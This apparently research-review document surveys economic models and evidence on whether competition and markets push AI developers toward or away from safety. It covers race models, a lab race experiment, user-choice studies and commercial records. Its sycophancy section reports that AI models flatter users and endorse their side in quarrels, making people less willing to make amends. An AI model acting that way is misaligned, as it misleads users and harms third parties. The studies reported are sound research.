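Competition still makes companies stop later. In one example, companies that always split the market evenly stop after about 1.0 units of time at full speed. If market share depends on who is ahead, the more advanced company stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. If companies take long enough to learn that a competitor has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually.

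The outcome depends on the companies' trust in each other as well as on their information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

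Faster detection can even do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because a company then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both companies wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. These results assume that companies reason correctly about each other many steps ahead. Experiments with simulated races, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can test whether people do so.

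### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition might speed up the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

In one model, three developers each permanently set the share of their computing power that goes to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all three stand to gain. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but developers also spend longer at each level, which carries its own risk.

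Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, chosen to maximise the developers' combined payoff.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
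| Race in which speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race in which the prize is half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The gap between the race and the common rule comes from what each decision-maker counts. Another month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers the total hazard by enough. Under the common rule, "enough" is just the discount rate, 0.25% a month. For a racing developer, it is

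*N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *p*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *k* the sensitivity of the prize to speed and *p* the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With *N* = 3, *k* = 0.075 and *p* = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each developer ignores the losses that a catastrophe of its own making would impose on the other two. The 7.5% is the contest, since a developer that delays alone hands part of its chance at the prize to its rivals.

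The contest for the prize and developers' disregard for some of the hazard they create multiply each other's effects, so no single percentage describes how much of the race is due to the prize. By the formula, removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If we first make each developer count all the hazard its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average over the two orders is 65%, but it drops to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

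One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. This result is more pessimistic than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals follow a credible commitment. In Gan's baseline, a small cut by one developer has essentially no effect on the others, and with a smaller prize it would make them speed up. Restraint in this model means slowing research, so a developer that paused only its releases, as Anthropic did in November 2026, would not count as restrained.

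Publishing everything would work better in theory. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, each one's research would advance a shared frontier, and none could get ahead. Gan shows that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't address how fast they develop AI, so in the model each company gains as much from speeding up as before. If every developer put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the risk would still fall from 75% to 54%. But the developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which offsets part of the benefit. Under a common rule with the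 same safety share, the risk would be 4%. The model doesn't cover monitoring or oversight, so it can't be used to predict how well the accord's audits will work.

All these figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of *k* that produces this result. The model therefore shows what would have to be true if developers raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no value of *k* produces the assumed race. The direction of the main result is more robust than its size. With a full-speed takeoff of 36 months, the common rule still cuts research to almost nothing.

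### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from whether they let companies respond to each other. In Gan's model, developers fix their research shares at the start, so a voluntary pledge to go slowly collapses because each does better by breaking it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same pledge can hold because breaking it brings retaliation. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they see each other's released models but know much less about internal ones. Retaliation is probably also a weaker threat among half a dozen companies in several countries than between two, since each has to work out who cheated and whether the others will respond.

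The same difference explains the conflicting advice on transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams should know less about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that they should know more. A company that knows how capable its rival is is tempted to cut its safety margin, but one that learns promptly that a rival has sped up can respond, which discourages the rival from speeding up. A disclosure rule for AI developers would probably reveal both how capable a company is and when it speeds up.

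The models also differ in how the risk of disaster affects a company's decision. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. A developer that deploys first may win the prize but may also suffer the disaster. If it waits, its rival deploys first and the developer faces the same disaster without the prize. Since the developer faces the same risk either way, only the prize affects its choice. Tan concludes that a worse disaster deters nobody and widens what he calls the "suicide region", where companies deploy even though they expect a loss.

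The cancellation holds only if a developer's own choice doesn't change the chance of disaster. In the invented example of two companies deciding whether to build AGI, the second company's entry raised that chance from 40% to 50%, and entering was still worthwhile. But if a catastrophe cost each company 300 instead of 200, the second company would expect to lose 125 by entering and 120 by staying out, so it would stay out. Tan notes that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches the opposite conclusion, that a large enough risk produces stable cooperation. In their model, companies choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

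He proposes either sharing the prize or making the company that deploys liable for twice the loss a disaster would cause each player. Sharing the prize looks more practical, because a developer would be unable to pay in exactly the disasters for which it owed the most. Tan replies that the threat of liability can still deter developers, because they don't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

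The share of disasters that would hurt the companies matters more for market incentives. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, *h* counts only disasters that end both companies' profits. If the true hazard is 0.03 a year, but only a third of the disasters would put the developers out of business and the rest would harm other people, the companies act on a hazard of 0.01. With the figures used earlier, this moves them from the range where pacing is possible to the range where only racing lasts. A hospital break-in that leaves every developer's revenue intact adds nothing to *h*. Shared danger can therefore restrain competitors without any help from customers or courts, but only if it threatens the competitors themselves.

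The value of coming first is also uncertain. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that followers can cheaply match the best model about six months after it appears, and that this will probably continue. If so, arriving first is worth less than race models assume. In Gan's model, making the prize half as sensitive to speed cuts the share of computing power used for research from 50% to 8%. But a six-month lead could matter far more once AI is doing the research, since in Gan's full-speed scenario the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months. And if followers drive profit margins toward zero, as Goldstein and Salib think possible, developers also lose the profits that give them a reason to protect their reputations.

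Race models usually assume that safety only sets a developer back and that nobody pays extra for it. Armstrong and colleagues subtract each unit of safety directly from a team's score, and Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the developers' payoff. Laufer and colleagues instead assume that customers pay for safety. Each assumption fits part of what developers do. Fixing an assistant that deletes files need not set a company back, because the fix also improves the product. But a race leads companies to cut safety work that customers don't pay for, such as testing whether a model could help build a weapon.

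## Experiments on racing and on what users choose

Race models assume that companies reason correctly about their rivals, and reputation models assume that customers reward the safety they can see. Researchers have tested related ideas on people recruited online. In one experiment, participants acted as companies in a technology race. In others, participants chose between AI assistants or rated the assistants' answers.

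### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired up participants and gave each the role of a company. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. Each move also earned points:

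| Player's move | Points if rival plays Safe | Points if rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points. But a winner who had played Unsafe could have a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a cap, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% cap had a 20% chance of losing everything.

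Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and 64% of the time under a 10% cap that the researchers added later. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in how often participants chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

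The size of the prize may explain why the cap mattered so little. If a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and both players always choose Safe, each ends with 59 points, including half the prize. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, the first finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even under the 90% cap, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk, so the first player's expected score rises to about 99. The second player gets 8.6, but could have restored the tie with one Unsafe move, for an expected score of 54. Matching an unsafe rival therefore made sense under every cap.

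People seem to have matched their rivals. In the fullest regression, which covers 2,888 decisions, the coefficient on a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). This multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this idea. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third (log-odds coefficient of −0.296 per step ahead, *p* = 0.048). The effect is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move, and the estimate has the opposite sign after a player's own Unsafe move.

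Both patterns came from exploratory analysis. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, and its coefficient on the rival's move is only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). They also warn that the coefficients don't isolate the causal effect of one move on the next. People probably copy an unsafe rival when the rules reward it, but the experiment doesn't reliably estimate how strongly.

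Another important difference from the models was that the risk in the race was private rather than shared. A setback cost the winner their own earnings and did not affect the loser, so participants had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness, except that it might make them lose the prize.

Players still had something to gain from joint restraint. Over nine rounds under the 90% cap, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. Players also saw each other's moves after every round, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model helps companies keep pacing. Yet most moves were Unsafe. This suggests that restraint can be hard to sustain even when it is visible and benefits both players, at least between strangers who meet once and can't talk.

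The experiment does not show that competition itself made people less careful, because everyone had one rival and played for the same prize. Testing that would require varying the prize or the number of rivals.

### How a choice experiment puts a price on privacy

Experiments on users examine the other source of pressure on developers, which is what customers will pay for. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

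People find it hard to say what privacy is worth to them in dollars. A choice experiment avoids asking them directly and works out the value from the trade-offs they make. Zou gives each plan a score:

*V* = *b*₁ × review + *b*₂ × training + *b*₃ × sponsorship + *b*₄ × price.

Each of the first three features counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is then

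exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>)).

The analysis finds the values of *b* that best fit people's choices. Dividing *b*₁ by *b*₄ gives the price cut that would offset human review. In Zou's data, an extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, and human review made them 11.6 points less likely. Human review therefore deterred people about as much as an $11 monthly price rise.

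| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

The value participants placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, which suggests that they took the choices seriously, although nobody actually paid anything. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that the median amount people said they would pay for an AI agent ranged from $2 a month for emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. Taken literally, the two sets of figures would mean that people would pay more to keep reviewers out of their conversations than for the agent itself. Zou describes the dollar figures as relative valuations, and they are more reliable as a ranking of the three features than as a forecast of what a company could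 charge.

People's past behavior also suggests caution. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing this predicted their use of such tools better than concern did. A developer that treats data carefully therefore has to make sure its customers know about it.

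In some experiments, participants' choices have real consequences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants. Only those who bid at least what the service cost to provide could buy it, and they paid that cost whatever they bid, so participants did best to bid what the subscription was worth to them. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that would disclose data leaks, and on average their bids were close to the theoretical optimum. This result is encouraging for market discipline, although the risk was easy to calculate and fell on the bidders themselves.

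All these experiments concern protection for the customer. In the example of the criminal who uses an AI model to break into a hospital, none of Zou's three features would help the hospital. The feature most valuable to customers, a promise that staff will never read conversations, might hurt it, because the developer would find it harder to investigate someone planning an attack.

### How much flattery users want

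AI models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. If customers like flattery, companies have a commercial reason to provide it even when it does harm.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people like sycophantic replies. They ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return for advice.

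The same replies made people more certain that they were right, and between 10% and 28% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Part of that harm is an externality, because it falls on the other person in the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first consulted a chatbot. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it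 raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

Participants liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a marginally significant difference. These effects are tiny; using the newer of two OpenAI models instead of the older one raised demand by more than five percentage points. Still, the results give a company no reason to think that more flattery would win customers.

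To find out whether companies were supplying flattering models, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But none was as one-sided as the deliberately flattering chatbot, and one-sidedness has shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only each model's first reply, so it would miss a model that became more flattering later in a conversation.

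The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and in the live chats the rate of endorsement matched that of leading products. They had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the level of flattery in existing products and increased it. Users may well prefer the current level of flattery to either criticism or more flattery.

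The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants for good decisions, so a chatbot that just agreed with them could cost them money. Despite its flattery, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, and it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more flattering chatbot had almost no such effect. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend has no payment at stake and may mainly want to hear that the friend was wrong.

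Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, while Conlon and Schwardmann acted on the choices of a randomly selected 1% of participants, so everyone had a small reason to answer honestly.

If products are already close to the level of flattery that users like best, competition should stop a developer from going much further. But competition gives developers no reason to cut back, even if less flattery would benefit the people their users quarrel with.

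### What people say they value and what they rate highly

Companies use users' ratings to train models and to judge whether a product is popular. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares such ratings with what the same people had said they wanted. It uses a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first scored the importance of several qualities in an AI model's answers. Safety averaged 80.5 out of 100, and helpfulness averaged 89.6. The participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and they rated each answer from 1 to 100.

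Chen and colleagues estimated how ratings varied with features of the text across 29,347 answers. The table gives the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

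People who call safety important thus gave almost no extra credit for cautious wording, and they marked answers down for refusing. But the amount of cautious wording in an answer is a poor measure of safety, because it had almost nothing to do with how safe people thought the answer was. These ratings are therefore not good evidence that people are insincere about safety.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a different measure, based on how other participants had judged each model. On average across seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Stated priorities seem to be real, but they relate to an overall impression of a model and do little to predict which features of an answer people will reward. A developer could profit from that impression without doing the less visible safety work. The profit might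 be small, however, because most of the participants' favourite answers already seemed safe to them. They gave those answers an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, higher than for any other quality.

The penalty for refusals is more worrying for third parties. A model often protects a stranger by refusing to help the user, and a developer that trained on ratings like these would teach its model to refuse less often. The data can't show how many refusals were justified. Most participants presumably had harmless requests, and a refusal that protects nobody deserves a low rating. Models have also changed a great deal since 2023.

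### Safety for other people

None of these experiments asked customers to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers. The closest evidence is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in which 14,239 people chose between AI policies. Its method resembles Zou's, except that the policies had no price. Making safety a policy's objective raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, with effects ranging from about 1 to 22 points across countries. Putting tech firms in charge lowered the chance by 2.9 points.

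Respondents' objection to tech firms depended on where AI was used. It lowered support for a policy by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but by only 0.6 for the workplace, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The people a police or military system could harm are rarely its buyers. Respondents therefore trusted companies least where customers have the least reason to protect the people at risk, though respondents weren't asked for their reasons.

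People give up nothing by supporting a policy in a survey, so their answers don't show what they would do as customers. Someone might sincerely want AI developers to protect hospitals and still buy the cheapest assistant. Customers, like companies, are tempted to free-ride, because one subscription makes almost no difference to any hospital, whereas a law would bind every developer.

Researchers could test this by adding another feature to a choice experiment like Zou's. One plan might block requests that could help someone attack a hospital, but also sometimes block legitimate security work. The price at which people stopped choosing that plan would show how much they would pay for a stranger's safety. A version with real subscriptions would be better, because people may exaggerate their generosity when they aren't spending their own money.

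### From participants to companies

The experiments on users are a better guide to market incentives than the racing experiments, at least for individual subscribers. Participants who pick a chatbot are doing roughly what customers do, whereas playing a company for twenty minutes is unlike running one. None of the experiments included businesses that buy AI for thousands of employees and can hire experts, ask for test results and negotiate contracts.

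In the race experiment, the players had no customers to lose, no staff who might resign and no victims who could sue. This makes it useful for studying rivalry by itself, but removes most of the market incentives that might restrain a real developer. An AI company has weeks to consider a release and lawyers to warn it of the risks, so it might be less likely to copy a reckless rival on impulse, though competing for billions of dollars could make it more likely to do so deliberately. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, and the 56% rate of Unsafe play is not an estimate of how often companies cut corners.

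Experiments on real firms would be more convincing, and economists have run some, including one that changed how factories' pollution auditors were paid. AI developers are harder to study this way because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, too few to divide into treatment and control groups, and each would have to agree to take part.

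## What sales, investors, insurers and lawsuits show

Most evidence about real AI companies comes from commercial records, such as business purchases and share prices. Unlike most of the experiments, these records involve large sums of real money. But a developer that changes its safety practices usually changes its products and prices in the same months, so it is hard to tell which change affected the figures.

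### Do businesses pay for safety?

Anthropic has a reputation as the more cautious of the two leading AI developers, and in 2026 it passed OpenAI among American business customers. If businesses chose it for its caution, that would be strong evidence that safety helps attract customers.

The figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and can see what its customers pay for. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that 24.4% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in February 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put Anthropic's share at 34.4% in April and OpenAI's at 32.3%. By October, Anthropic's share was 44.8% and OpenAI's was 40.6%, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The shift was fastest among new customers. Axios' *The AI spending flip* reported that Anthropic received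 73% of first-time buyers' spending in March, up from half ten weeks earlier.

Records of what buyers pay for are better evidence than surveys of what they say they prefer, especially surveys by venture capital firms that own part of an AI developer and profit if it looks popular. But Ramp's sample of more than 70,000 American organisations is not representative. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) points out that it includes many technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems. Ramp also counts customers rather than dollars, even though 1% of businesses provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

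Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, doubts that performance alone explains Anthropic's rise. Businesses often choose the cheaper of two similar products. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, cost more than OpenAI's Codex and was roughly as good, yet Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to meet demand for it. He suggests that Claude had become "cool", partly because of a backlash against OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

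The dates don't fit that explanation very well. Anthropic refused on February 26, so its record gain in February came almost entirely before the backlash. It had also drawn level with OpenAI among new buyers around the start of the year. Coding is a simpler explanation. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and engineers were among Anthropic's earliest enthusiasts. In the spring, Kharazian listed rising costs, outages and the ease of switching to Codex as threats to Anthropic's lead, but not safety. The fastest-growing developer in October was Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which Kharazian thinks is following Anthropic's path with a good coding product and a popular agent.

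Many businesses pay both of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which does little to reward either one for being safer than the other. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of all the businesses buying AI.

Anthropic's higher prices could still help safety. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller stays honest because it would lose its profit margin if customers left. A developer that earns more because people think it is responsible could lose that extra income in a scandal, even if its customers never asked about safety testing. This gives it a reason to protect its image, but not necessarily to prevent rare disasters.

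### A safeguard that customers resisted

A dispute over data storage is a more direct test because it concerned a safeguard that protects other people as well as customers. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began storing business customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that an attacker can spread an attack across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it may miss the attack.

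Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. OpenAI and other rivals still offered to store nothing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue".

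Fable 5 sold slowly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in the model's first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top model, made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. But Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol. Kharazian first blamed the price, and by August he also blamed the storage rules. Sales figures alone can't separate the effect of the price from that of the storage rules.

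Anthropic kept the monitoring but changed who holds the data. Under a system it designed with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of the largest American banks, the data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans it for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Individual subscribers also dislike human review. In Zou's experiment, it put people off about as much as an $11 price rise.

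The new arrangement works well if a criminal has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. But if the customer itself is misusing the model, the warning goes to the organisation with the least reason to act on it. Anthropic limits the arrangement to organisations whose privacy or legal obligations make the 30-day rule difficult, so a criminal who opens an ordinary business account still falls under that rule. Market pressure therefore weakened this safeguard without removing it. The temporary concession may be larger, since some customers can use the model with no stored data until the new system is ready.

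A researcher trying to find out what customers would pay for safety would need the same model on sale at the same price with and without a safeguard. Anthropic almost created this comparison when it exempted some customers from storage, but it announced the exemption alongside Fable 5.1, a new model that it expected to cost 25% less for typical work. If Fable sales rose afterwards, the cause could have been the exemption, the lower price or the better model.

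### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Customers can also punish a developer for restricting how they use its models. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording, and it refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

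A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. The Pentagon also made other companies stop buying, since the designation restricts what its contractors can use. Hegseth had said contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law did not go that far, and Anthropic said the formal notice covered only work on defence contracts.

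The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that Anthropic's executives described to the court after the company sued. The finance chief said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One partner moved a project for the US drug regulator to a rival's model, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers wrote in with worries. The individual deals are better evidence than the forecast, because a company asking a court for protection has an incentive to describe the largest plausible loss.

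Investors gave Anthropic little encouragement to hold out. Some worried that the refusal could hurt the brand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*, and its finance chief told the court that the dispute would make raising money more expensive.

Consumers reacted the other way. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 28, and Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by 37% and then 51% on successive days, and it became the top free app in Apple's US rankings.

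The effect on OpenAI's business was much smaller than these percentages suggest. ChatGPT's daily American users fell only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. Claude had also been rising in the app rankings before the dispute. 9to5Mac reported that it first entered the top ten of Apple's US App Store on February 13, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

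Still, OpenAI's conduct did change around the time of the protest. On March 3 the company said it was renegotiating the agreement to explicitly prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Users, journalists and perhaps OpenAI's own staff were objecting at the same time, so we can't say how much the app deletions contributed. The episode suggests that some customers will act on behalf of other people, at least when the issue is in the news and acting takes almost no effort.

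The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic lasted well beyond the spring. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will. Anthropic's wider business kept growing, at least by Ramp's count, though that count probably includes few large defence contractors. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might not have been able to refuse.

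### Which harms companies report to investors

Investors can hardly punish a company for a risk they don't know about. Companies that register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Some people argue that this disclosure is enough to protect the public, because harm to others eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company.

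In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested that argument on AI. They sorted 9,001 reported incidents in which AI caused harm into 24 types of risk, and sorted the AI risks in 18,229 filings from 328 companies the same way. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether a company responsible had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

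| Incidents | Risk type missing from filings both before and after |
|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to society as a whole | 78% |

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had disclosed more system failures only because their filings discuss such risks more. They shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents in the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29% of social harms in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data. The gap also appears within individual companies. Microsoft, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before 60% of its system failures but none of its social harms.

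Disclosure of most risks has improved since ChatGPT appeared. The share of all incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of social harms barely changed, with 99% missing before 2024 and 96% since.

Cyberattacks and weapons were among the better-disclosed risks, but this may not help the hospital in the earlier example, because a company that warns investors about cyberattacks may mainly fear attacks on itself. Fraud is closer to the hospital's case, because in most fraud incidents an outsider or a user misused the company's AI against someone else. Companies failed to disclose 42% of fraud incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues partly blame the law, which largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

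The study measures disclosure, not cost, so it can't show whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company failed to report the cost. The first explanation is more likely for social harms such as disinformation, which rarely gives any one person a legal claim. Matching by type also favors the companies, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes counts as disclosure of a particular mistake. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

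The study also leaves out the private companies that matter most here. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by August 2026. Both may hold some of the largest share offerings in history, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). A US listing might affect control of their boards, and it would also require them to disclose material risks. If their disclosures resemble those of other companies, they will cover unreliable products more than damage to society.

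### Share prices after an incident

Economists measure investors' reaction to bad news with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved on ordinary market news and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If a share that normally follows the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns around the event.

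*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the most dramatic result for AI, an average loss of 21.04%. But that average covers only five American banks and financial firms, so one very bad case could dominate it. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would produce nearly the same average. Across the whole financial industry, the loss over three days was 0.13%. Both figures are for financial firms, so they are weak evidence about companies that build AI models.

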